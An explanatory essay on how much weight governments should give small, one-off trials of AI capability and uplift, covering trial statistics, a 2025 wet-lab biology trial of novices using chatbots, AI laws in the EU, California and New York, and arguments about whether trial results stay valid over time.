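# How policymakers should weigh small, quickly dated trials of AI capability

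## What AI capability trials are and how governments use them

A capability trial measures what an AI system can do, or what people can do with its help, on set tasks at one point in time. AI companies run them before releasing a model. Government institutes run them to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and academics run them to learn whether programmers or lawyers get more done with AI. Officials use the results when they write rules for AI companies.

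Many of these trials are small, cover a handful of tasks and happen only once. Developers often replace the tested model within months. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much weight a government should give one such result.

### Benchmarks, agent tests and uplift trials

The cheapest capability trial is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score AI models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes a typical example. The institute, a government body, keeps two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Human experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. The best models beat the experts' score by up to 60%. The institute can put the same questions to each new model and compare the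 scores.

Benchmarks are convenient, but *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) lists five weaknesses. Fixed questions miss what happens when real users interact with a system. They often test a proxy for the skill that matters, such as a bar exam for legal reasoning. Test questions can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Once models get nearly everything right, the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Finally, most benchmarks measure technical performance, not whether the system helped anyone.

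Tests of AI agents are somewhat closer to real work. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Researchers give it a goal in a simulated setting and check whether it succeeds. In late 2023 the best models finished fewer than 5% of the UK institute's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour; by mid-2025 they finished over 40%. Scores like these depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and user skill to get a system to show its abilities. In late 2024, the best software that outside developers had built around models raised the average success rate on one programming benchmark by almost 40% over a model with a basic set-up. A tester who skips elicitation will underrate the model, and the institute acknowledges that its own results may generally underestimate what models can do.

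Neither kind of test shows what a person can do with the model, which is often what a government wants to know. Uplift is how much access to an AI system improves people's performance, compared with people who lack that access. An uplift trial measures this, usually by choosing at random which people or tasks get AI access. The word "uplift" implies a gain, but a trial can also find no change or a loss, as Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

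Uplift trials are also hard to repeat. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on randomized controlled trials, draws on interviews with 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials. One said of reviewers' requests for results on another model, "It's not a static benchmark that you can just re-run." The researchers would have to recruit a new group of people, which they often can't afford.

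### An uplift trial from recruitment to result

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a new chatbot helps untrained people carry out a laboratory procedure. This example and its numbers are invented, but the trial design is ordinary.

Researchers recruit 100 university students through a mailing list. Statisticians call this a convenience sample because it consists of people who were easy to reach. The ministry is worried about people who would use the skill to do harm, but nobody can recruit them. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees likewise said that researchers who study misuse have to make do with students or professionals, whose motives differ from an attacker's.

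The next step is random assignment, in which a computer picks 50 students to work with the chatbot and 50 to work without it. If the students chose for themselves, the keenest might all pick the chatbot, and the trial would partly measure keenness. With random assignment, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, which statisticians can account for.

The 50 students without the chatbot are the control arm. Some researchers let the control arm search the internet, others allow only non-AI software, and a few provide a human expert. A chatbot may look impressive compared with no help at all but ordinary compared with a search engine, so a reported uplift means little unless the reader knows what the control arm had. Researchers also have to stop the control arm from cheating. One interviewee compared this with a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the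 drug, whereas a student can open a rival chatbot on a phone. Researchers can't easily hide from participants which group they are in either, so some of the measured effect may come from what people expect AI to do for them.

At the end, 15 of the 50 students with the chatbot complete the procedure, compared with 10 of the 50 controls. The effect size is the size of that difference, and researchers can express it in several ways. The success rate is 10 percentage points higher in the chatbot group, at 30% compared with 20%. The risk ratio, which is one group's rate divided by the other's, is 30/20, or 1.5. Statisticians say "risk" even when the outcome is a good one. The odds ratio divides one group's odds of success by the other's. Those odds are 15 to 35 with the chatbot and 10 to 40 without it, which gives a ratio of about 1.7.

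It helps to check whether a headline number is an odds ratio or a risk ratio. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used AI to write protocols for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure, had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with people who had only the internet. The success rate itself rose by a smaller factor. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an assumed figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean about 54% of the AI group did, a risk ratio of 2.7, which is still a large effect.

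A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with a trial's data, given its assumptions. For the invented trial, the usual method takes the logarithm of the risk ratio and computes its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would bounce around from sample to sample:

√(1/15 − 1/50 + 1/10 − 1/50) ≈ 0.36

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.75 to 3.0. The data are compatible with a chatbot that cuts success by a quarter and with one that triples it. Because the interval includes 1, meaning no effect, the researchers report no statistically significant effect. This null result is easy to misread as proof that the chatbot doesn't help. The UK institute's interval ran from 2.8 to 7.9, so even its lower end was well above 1.

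A trial's statistical power is the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size if the effect were real. If the chatbot truly raised success from 20% to 30%, a trial with 50 people in each arm would reach statistical significance only about one time in five. Raising that chance to the customary 80% would take about 290 people per arm. Larger effects are easier to detect. If the chatbot had doubled success to 40%, the small trial would have had roughly a 60% chance of detecting it. For new causal claims, Kelly and colleagues want a stricter threshold, which a useless chatbot would pass by luck once in 200 trials instead of the usual once in 20. Under that threshold, the ministry would need about 500 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 20% to 30%.

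If the ministry paid for all 1,000 students and got a clear answer, it would learn something about students like these, doing this procedure in this laboratory with this version of the chatbot. Recruiting more of the same students would not improve the trial's external validity, which is the extent to which a result holds for people, tasks, places or systems other than those studied.

### How big real uplift trials are

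The invented trial is about the size of a typical real one. The 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, and the median was 110. Only three had more than 1,000. All but one were randomized trials that compared people who had AI with a control group. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies, and seven studies dealt at least partly with worst-case misuse.

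These figures describe 16 studies, not the whole field. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The team approached 53 experts, but 37 did not take part, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company. Three of the studies will probably never become public, for commercial or security reasons. The material companies do publish can lack detail. One interviewee complained that the documents accompanying a new model often omit whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

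### How trial results reach governments

The European Union's general law on AI, the AI Act, mandates evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones), as Paskov and colleagues note. Makers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and obtain access for that purpose, order a company to fix problems, and impose fines, according to the Yicai reporter 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the office sent its first formal requests for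 information on August 24. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at only 36. Separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI will follow in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

California relies on disclosure through Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). These developers must publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the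 extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months by default, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally.

The statute lets the company choose its tests and requires neither a minimum sample size nor a control arm. But its definition of catastrophic risk includes a comparison much like the one in an uplift trial. A risk counts if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for example through expert-level help with a weapon, unless the risk comes from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company that wants to show whether this exception covers its model has good reason to run a trial with an internet-only control arm.

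New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its amended text closely follows California's law, with the same computing and revenue cut-offs and the same summaries of assessments. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state opened its registration portal in November 2026, and on November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). All three laws could be short-lived, because in September 2026 US senators were negotiating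 a draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The thresholds in these frameworks began as voluntary promises by several developers to strengthen safeguards once tests showed that a model had reached a given level of capability. California and New York now require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a threshold that a company set for itself can have legal force. Kelly and colleagues found that many of these thresholds refer to increasing what people can do without specifying whether the person in the comparison already has AI. The same model may show almost no uplift if the control group has an older chatbot, but cross the threshold if the control group has only a search engine.

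Governments also produce their own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, using benchmarks, agent tests and uplift trials. In the United States, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, launched a task force with other agencies in November 2024 to test models for national security risks. The US government is also a large user of AI. A 2025 White House budget office memo, described by Ho and colleagues, requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before deploying it and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

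Part of the purpose of California's law is to generate evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. More trials would help only to the extent that officials can tell what each one means for cases outside it. An official in Sacramento or Brussels may have a summary of one trial in which about a hundred students attempted one procedure with a model that its developer has since replaced. The official has to use that summary to make a decision about more skilled or more determined people, procedures that nobody tested, and next year's model.

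## The case for letting one good trial change policy

Luca Righetti thinks officials should let a single trial count for a lot if the researchers ran it well. He works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and he helped run the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology. Active Site, a research nonprofit, carried out the trial in the summer of 2025 and found that AI access made no significant difference to the main outcome. In a February 2026 post, Righetti argues that the result is still very informative because benchmarks could no longer rule out the risk, most experts had expected a different result, and experts had never agreed on what beginners can do without AI.

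Righetti is one of the trial's two senior authors, so he has a stake in this, but readers can check most of his argument against the trial's numbers.

### Why benchmark scores left the question open

A low benchmark score used to be reassuring, because a model that did worse than biologists on questions about laboratory problems was unlikely to teach a beginner how to solve them. That reassurance ended in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. According to Righetti, AI models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

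A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. Experts write the questions in technical terms, and a model that answers them well may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask, can't spot a bad answer and has never worked in a lab.

SecureBio, a nonprofit, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the best-known benchmarks of AI capability in biology. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says the test came up throughout a congressional hearing on AI and biology. It also calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

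There was little other evidence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two early studies of people using AI. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the internet in working out how to create a biological threat. RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without AI. Both studies tested only planning on paper. The few hands-on studies either had ten or fewer participants or were short. A trial that put 153 people in a real laboratory for eight weeks therefore made up most of the public evidence on hands-on work.

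### What Active Site did

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Participants worked in the laboratory four hours a day, five days a week, for 39 sessions.

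All participants first took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Both groups could use the internet, but firewalls blocked the control group from AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen conversations for dangerous content.

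During the trial, the researchers added two newly released models, GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The trial therefore measured the effect of the models the three companies offered that summer, and nobody can attribute the result to a particular one.

The participants' five tasks were to practice measuring small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks were the core of the trial because together they modeled the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told participants the goal of each task but left them to find their own methods and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Participants could try as often as they liked.

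This was a good trial by the standards of the field. The team publicly registered its main outcome before participants started, so it couldn't later promote whichever outcome looked most interesting. It registered its analysis plan before learning who was in which group. Staff graded coded samples without knowing which group they came from, and only the two coordinators who collected the samples knew. The team lowered the threshold for success in virus production after the study ended, but while still blind to the groups. Four people in the control group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

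The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

### What the trial found

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about three times in four. Active Site points out in its summary that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the comparison.

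The rates for individual tasks look better for AI:

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, although the difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts. These results make a real benefit likely, but there are two reasons for caution. The team tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests.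 If AI were useless and the tests independent, there would still be almost a one-in-five chance that at least one came out significant. Leaving out people who attended fewer sessions can also undo some of the balance that random assignment created.

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis using a Bayesian model, which starts from rough assumptions and revises them with the data. The model combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Given the model's assumptions, the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range.) The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. For completing all three core tasks, they estimated that AI makes success 1.3 times as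 likely, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

The researchers also split the tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps and behind only at the last step of DNA assembly. Depending on the task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. Leading at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people must pass each step to reach the next, so an early lead tends to carry over to later ones. Still, the pattern fits a tool that helps beginners more with starting a task than with finishing it.

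Participants' opinions support the same conclusion. The AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between week two and week eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### Informative, but not a worst case

Hong and colleagues openly acknowledge that far fewer people finished the trial than planned, which left it too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success. They also say the tasks were much harder for beginners than pilot runs and expert advice had suggested.

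The tasks were also easier than the real process. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into a single project, and the DNA task was a simplified version. Passing all three core tasks therefore doesn't show that someone could complete the whole process alone. A difference on one task may also partly reflect what happened on another, because participants chose which tasks to attempt and when, some tasks became available later than others, and people could try to produce the virus only after succeeding with cells.

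The users had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failing experiment seems an obvious thing to show a chatbot. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over the study. Heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users. The researchers take this as a hint that good results may require more prompting skill than participants had. It could also mean that people who were struggling asked more questions, since the amount of use wasn't randomly assigned.

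For these reasons the researchers say their results may not be appropriate as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk." Such an estimate would measure how much the best AI could help a capable, determined person who has time to learn how to use it. The trial came close to that only in having the safety classifiers off. Otherwise it measured the average benefit to paid volunteers, mostly students, who could not study after hours or ask anyone for help, and who used general-purpose chatbots instead of specialized biology tools. A real attacker might do better than these volunteers but would also face the obstacles that the trial removed, so the 5.2% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

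Righetti accepts all this. He notes that the result of a trial like this depends on both what the model can do and how well participants use it, so it may understate the real-world effect. He thinks trial results may be "first among equals" but says they can't be the only basis for judging risk.

### What the trial taught that a benchmark couldn't

The main contribution of Active Site's trial was to show how poorly on-screen performance predicts success in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio had beginners answer difficult biology questions on a computer. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. In Active Site's laboratory, the best estimate was a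 1.4-fold gain, and there may have been no gain at all. Without the laboratory trial, an official might well conclude from the on-screen results that a beginner with a chatbot is now as dangerous as a virologist.

The first explanations for why the two results differ so much were probably too simple. A popular one is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay that compares the two trials, concludes that the mental obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. On this reading, the chatbots gave the students the knowledge they needed, but the students lacked the manual skill to apply it.

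*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, undermines this explanation. They reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Part of that task is choosing the right materials, which people can do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so most appeared to have failed at the lab work.

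But many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people in the AI group used the wrong combination in their last attempt, and four others used the wrong method. Only 29 people had any chance of success at the bench. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but 21% of the original 56. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. The people who chose correctly may also have been better at everything. But the transcripts show that the models often gave bad advice, as Hong and colleagues had already noticed. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

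Mak and other SecureBio researchers also think people overrate tacit knowledge in general. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that beginners can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks, although expert judgment takes years. The trial's control arm partly supports them. More than half of these untrained people learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, well above what Hong and colleagues had expected, but only 12% of the control arm produced the virus.

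An official could have drawn two lessons from the February paper. The first, that beginners using the AI of summer 2025 mostly failed at this work, is still supported. The second, that clumsiness at the bench would protect the public even as models improved, now looks much more doubtful, but nobody published the evidence against it for nine months. It is sensible for policymakers to trust what a trial measured more than anyone's early explanation of it.

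Even so, the second look is a reason to run trials like this. The notebooks and transcripts let researchers find the exact step where people went wrong, and they can now test newer models on that step without recruiting another 153 people. A benchmark score for the same models would not have shown how beginners misuse good advice or follow bad advice.

The trial wasn't unusually expensive either. It cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Staff time was scarcer than money, since four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year.

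### Does surprise make a result informative?

Righetti next argues that the result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 27% success rate with AI and 12% without. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%.

A surprising result is informative only if it would be much more likely under one view of the world than under another. If a power cut had ruined every sample in the building, a success rate of zero would have surprised the forecasters even more, but they would have learned nothing about AI from it.

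A control arm helps separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as a power cut, which would have affected both groups. In the real trial, both groups did worse than forecast, so the surprise came partly from the difficulty of the tasks and only partly from AI.

The data contradict some of the forecasters' expectations, but not all of them. With 4 successes out of 77, the 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about 2% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. The forecasts also implied that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, from 12% to 27%, and the data are hard to reconcile with a gain of more than about 7 points. In relative terms, the forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which remains possible because the trial's confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

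The two answers are compatible because doubling a small number leaves it small. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without AI, doubling that adds only 6.6 percentage points. Officials could learn a good deal from the trial about how many beginners could do this work with the AI of mid-2025, but much less about the factor by which AI improves a beginner's chances. Righetti is right that the result was informative about the number of beginners, but somewhat overstates how informative it was about the factor.

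There is a better argument than surprise for taking the null result seriously, and it comes from probability theory. Imagine an official who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI gives beginners substantial help in the laboratory. She sees a one-in-four chance that the trial will find a large effect, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 60%. Her estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Otherwise she already expects to change her mind in a particular direction and should do so now. If x is her estimate after a null result, then:

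0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × x = 30%

This gives x = 20%. If she had planned to be alarmed by a positive result and to ignore a null one, her beliefs would have been inconsistent. The numbers are invented. The drop would be much smaller if the trial had been unlikely to detect anything, but it couldn't be zero. Many people in AI policy would have cited this trial for years if 27% of the AI group had succeeded, so they can't reasonably give it no weight when 5% did.

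### A baseline for later trials

The third part of Righetti's case may be the most durable, because it depends on the half of the trial that didn't use AI. Before 2025, experts disagreed widely about what a beginner could do in a laboratory with only the internet. That starting point affects how much an uplift matters. If a future trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, to use Righetti's example, beginners would go from about 7% to about 22%. The same gain would matter less if most beginners could already do the work.

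These control results remain relevant when new models come out. The AI group used products that the companies soon replaced, but people with a search engine and YouTube will probably be about as good at growing cells in 2027 as they were in 2025.

The baseline is still rough. Five successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14%. The baseline applies only to these tasks, these success criteria and similar people, so a later trial that changed any of them would need a new control arm. In practice, even a trial that changed none of them would need one, to make sure that the two groups differed only in their access to AI. The older figures would then be a check on whether the new control arm had done unusually well or badly. "Internet only" is also getting harder to define. Active Site had to block AI summaries in ordinary search engines, and fewer and fewer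 people search without them.

If a government had treated expert-level benchmark scores as proof that beginners could already do this laboratory work, it should have stopped in February 2026. But the trial was no good reason to relax safeguards, and Righetti himself wants companies to build them before any trial shows an urgent need.

The result may not have reached the people who could have used it. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, came out five months after Hong and colleagues published the results. It doesn't mention the trial, though it discusses the limits of AI in biology and quotes an interview there in which the chemist Jennifer Doudna doubts that chatbots come up with new ideas. One short briefing is weak evidence about what officials know, but this was an obvious place for the trial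 to appear.

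## The case for giving a one-off trial little weight

Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, has run a one-off trial of his own, on social media, and no longer thinks such trials are worth much when the subject changes quickly. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016), he tested whether a stranger's rebuke could get white men on Twitter to stop using a racist slur against black people. According to Engadget's *'White' Twitter bots can help curb racism* (2016), he found 231 men who had harassed others this way and replied to them from accounts he controlled. Some accounts appeared to belong to a white man and others to a black man, and some had far more followers than others. The reply asked the harasser to remember that he was hurting real people. It worked best when it came from an apparently white man with many followers. The 50 men who received that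 version used the slur an estimated 186 fewer times in total over the next month, or almost four fewer times each, according to Quartz's *Racist tweeters can be convinced to stop spreading hate*.

In 2019 Munger published an essay that played down the value of experiments like this. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* he repeats its conclusion that one-off field experiments are less useful for studying online behavior than he once believed, because the knowledge they produce "decays too rapidly." He wasn't retracting his result, but Twitter kept changing, and it has since changed its owner and its name. A moderator who wanted to use the result a few years later had no good way to tell whether it still held.

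A bigger budget doesn't solve the problem. In 2020 Meta and 17 outside academics ran a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram that Munger calls the most ambitious social science of social media so far. One experiment showed some users posts in chronological order instead of an order chosen by an algorithm. In the summer of 2021 Instagram made its feed much more algorithmic to compete with TikTok, so by the time the study came out in 2023, the product it described no longer existed. Another experiment measured how leaving Facebook affected votes for Donald Trump, and the researchers wrote that the study could "constrain the discussion" of social media and democracy. Munger asks which claims people were making before the study that they can't make now.

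### When knowledge decays faster than it accumulates

*Knowledge Decays* (Munger 2019) starts from a method that economists use to apply a result from one place to another. Suppose a job-training program raised employment in one city, and officials in a second city want to know what it would do there. They can group the first city's participants by traits such as age and education, measure the effect in each group, and average those effects, weighting each group by its share of people in the second city.

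This works only under some strong assumptions. The program has to be the same in both cities, and the cities can't differ in anything important that nobody measured. There also has to be enough overlap between them, which economists call the support condition:

δ < Pr(D = 1 | X = x) < 1 − δ, for some δ > 0 and every x

X stands for the measured conditions, such as a person's age, and x is a particular value of X. D is 1 for people in the second city and 0 for people in the first. The formula requires every value of X to occur in both places. If the second city has jobseekers over 60 and the first had none, the first city's results can't show what training does for them.

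Munger then replaces the second city with the future. Every prediction has to hold in a future with conditions that no past study observed. His example is press censorship, which used to get governments favorable coverage. Scholars could have studied this a hundred times before the mid-2000s, and in every study a variable called Smartphone would have been zero. By the Arab Spring, enough people had camera phones and internet access that censorship no longer had the same effect. In the formula, anyone with Smartphone = 1 has to come from the future, so Pr(D = 1 | Smartphone = 1) is exactly 1 and the condition fails, no matter how many of the earlier studies scholars had done.

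To describe how fast this happens, Munger uses two quantities. Let X(t) be the set of conditions that exist at time t. Then r is the shortest wait until the set gains a new member, and d is the wait until none of the old ones is left:

x ∉ X(t + d) for every x in X(t)

At that point, whatever researchers learned at time t is completely out of date. Munger defines r and d as lengths of time but then treats them as rates, so that a "high" r means fast change. It's easier to use 1/r and 1/d, which rise as those times get shorter. His argument needs only a comparison. If a field takes longer to learn things than those things take to go out of date, its stock of usable knowledge shrinks even while it publishes more.

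Munger admits that complete decay is an extreme case. People still apply old findings by judging which old situation most resembles the new one. He objects that they make this judgment loosely, after researchers have taken enormous care over the experiment. He says time isn't the main source of error for most questions in social science, but it becomes a leading one when the subject changes as fast as the internet does. AI surely qualifies, since Active Site had to add two new models partway through its trial.

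### Why time is harder to deal with than place

A trial's result is specific to one group of people, one site, one version of the treatment and one date. With enough work, researchers can deal with some of these limits by drawing people at random from a whole population, and even sites at random from a list. But Dimmery and Munger (2025), in *Enough?*, point out that nobody can draw a date at random. An experiment can't take place before someone has thought of it, and no one can guarantee a 5% chance that a given design will run between 2200 and 2210. A health ministry could choose the students, laboratories and chatbots for a trial by lottery, but it couldn't include next year's chatbot.

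Rubin's *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions* summarizes a June 2026 preprint in which Munger compares the speed of experimentation with the speed at which the subject changes. An experiment is "contained" if people can plausibly repeat the procedure and expect the same result, and one way to achieve this is to experiment much faster than the subject changes. A benchmark does fairly well on this measure because it is quick to rerun, but Active Site's trial, which took more than a year of work, does badly.

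Munger (2025) makes a more radical version of this argument in *Experiments as Performance Art*. He says that the effects found in randomized trials can't be generalized to other times and places. US ethics rules define research as work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge," so he concludes, and insists he is serious, that randomized trials aren't research and don't need ethics approval. He regards experiments as a kind of performance that helps people see society differently.

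The view that nothing carries over from one model to the next goes too far to be of use to a government. If it were true, no evidence from last week, from a trial or any other source, could guide a decision this week. In an older argument among development economists, a World Bank employee made the related point that critics blame randomized trials for problems that other studies share. An official who discounts a trial because the model is old can't then rely on an expert's impressions of the same model.

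### What an official has to know besides the result

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright are also wary of applying trial results elsewhere, but their argument doesn't depend on time. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018), they start from the fact that causes rarely work alone. A television left on can burn a house down, but only if other conditions, which they call support factors, are also present, such as faulty wiring and material that catches fire easily. If w stands for a person's support factors, the treatment's effect on that person is a function θ(w), and a trial estimates the average of θ(w) over its participants. That estimate applies to another group only if the group has the same average of θ(w).

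Suppose, for example, that a chatbot raises the success rate by 30 percentage points among people who know what to ask, and does nothing for anyone else. If a third of a trial's participants know what to ask, the trial will find an average gain of about 10 points. In a group where 90% know what to ask, the same chatbot would produce an average gain of 27 points. Even a flawless trial could therefore understate the gain for the second group by a factor of almost three.

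Munger's *Against Replication* describes a trial in which people jumped, with or without a parachute, from an airplane on the ground. Anyone who read only that the parachutes made no difference to survival would miss the one support factor that matters, the airplane's height.

Repeating a trial doesn't necessarily reveal why its result holds. Deaton and Cartwright borrow an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, in which a chicken learns from long experience that the farmer's morning visit means food, until he wrings her neck on Christmas morning. A randomized trial would have led her to the same conclusion as her experience did, when she needed to know why the farmer was feeding her.

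Nor can researchers simply test every combination of conditions. In *Against Replication*, Munger imagines a field with 100 contexts, 100 treatments, 100 kinds of participants and 100 outcomes. That makes 100 million combinations. At 1,000 experiments a year, it would take 100,000 years to try each one once. (Munger says 100 million years, which seems to be a slip.)

Some results do hold up in many places, usually for good reasons. Paying poor parents to send their children to school has raised attendance in many countries. Deaton and Cartwright note that this works only if parents want the money and don't object too much to schooling, there is a staffed school nearby, and the agency in charge cares about the families. An official can check each of these conditions before copying the policy, which is why Deaton and Cartwright want researchers to find out "why things work" and not only "what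 works."

Policymakers can also keep using a trial's result long after the evidence for it has come into doubt. The RAND health experiment, which published its main results in the late 1980s, found that medical spending fell by 0.1% to 0.2% for each 1% increase in what patients had to pay. People designing health policy have used that figure ever since, almost as a universal constant. Yet Deaton and Cartwright cite later researchers who argue that recent studies don't replicate it, and that even the original evidence for it may be weak.

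Deaton and Cartwright object to "magical thinking" about trials, not to trials themselves. They list several uses that require no extrapolation, including providing a counterexample to a general claim. Active Site's trial does this, which gives us a decent answer to Munger's question about what people can no longer say. They can no longer say that any model that outscores virologists on written questions will get beginners through the laboratory work, because there is now a case where that didn't happen. The counterexample will still hold when new models come out, but it shows only that the inference can fail, not that it will fail next time.

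### Carrying a result forward by understanding it

Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, think Munger is too pessimistic. They take up a 2023 version of his argument: applying a result to a new setting requires knowledge of that setting, a prediction applies a result to a future setting, and nobody can have knowledge of the future.

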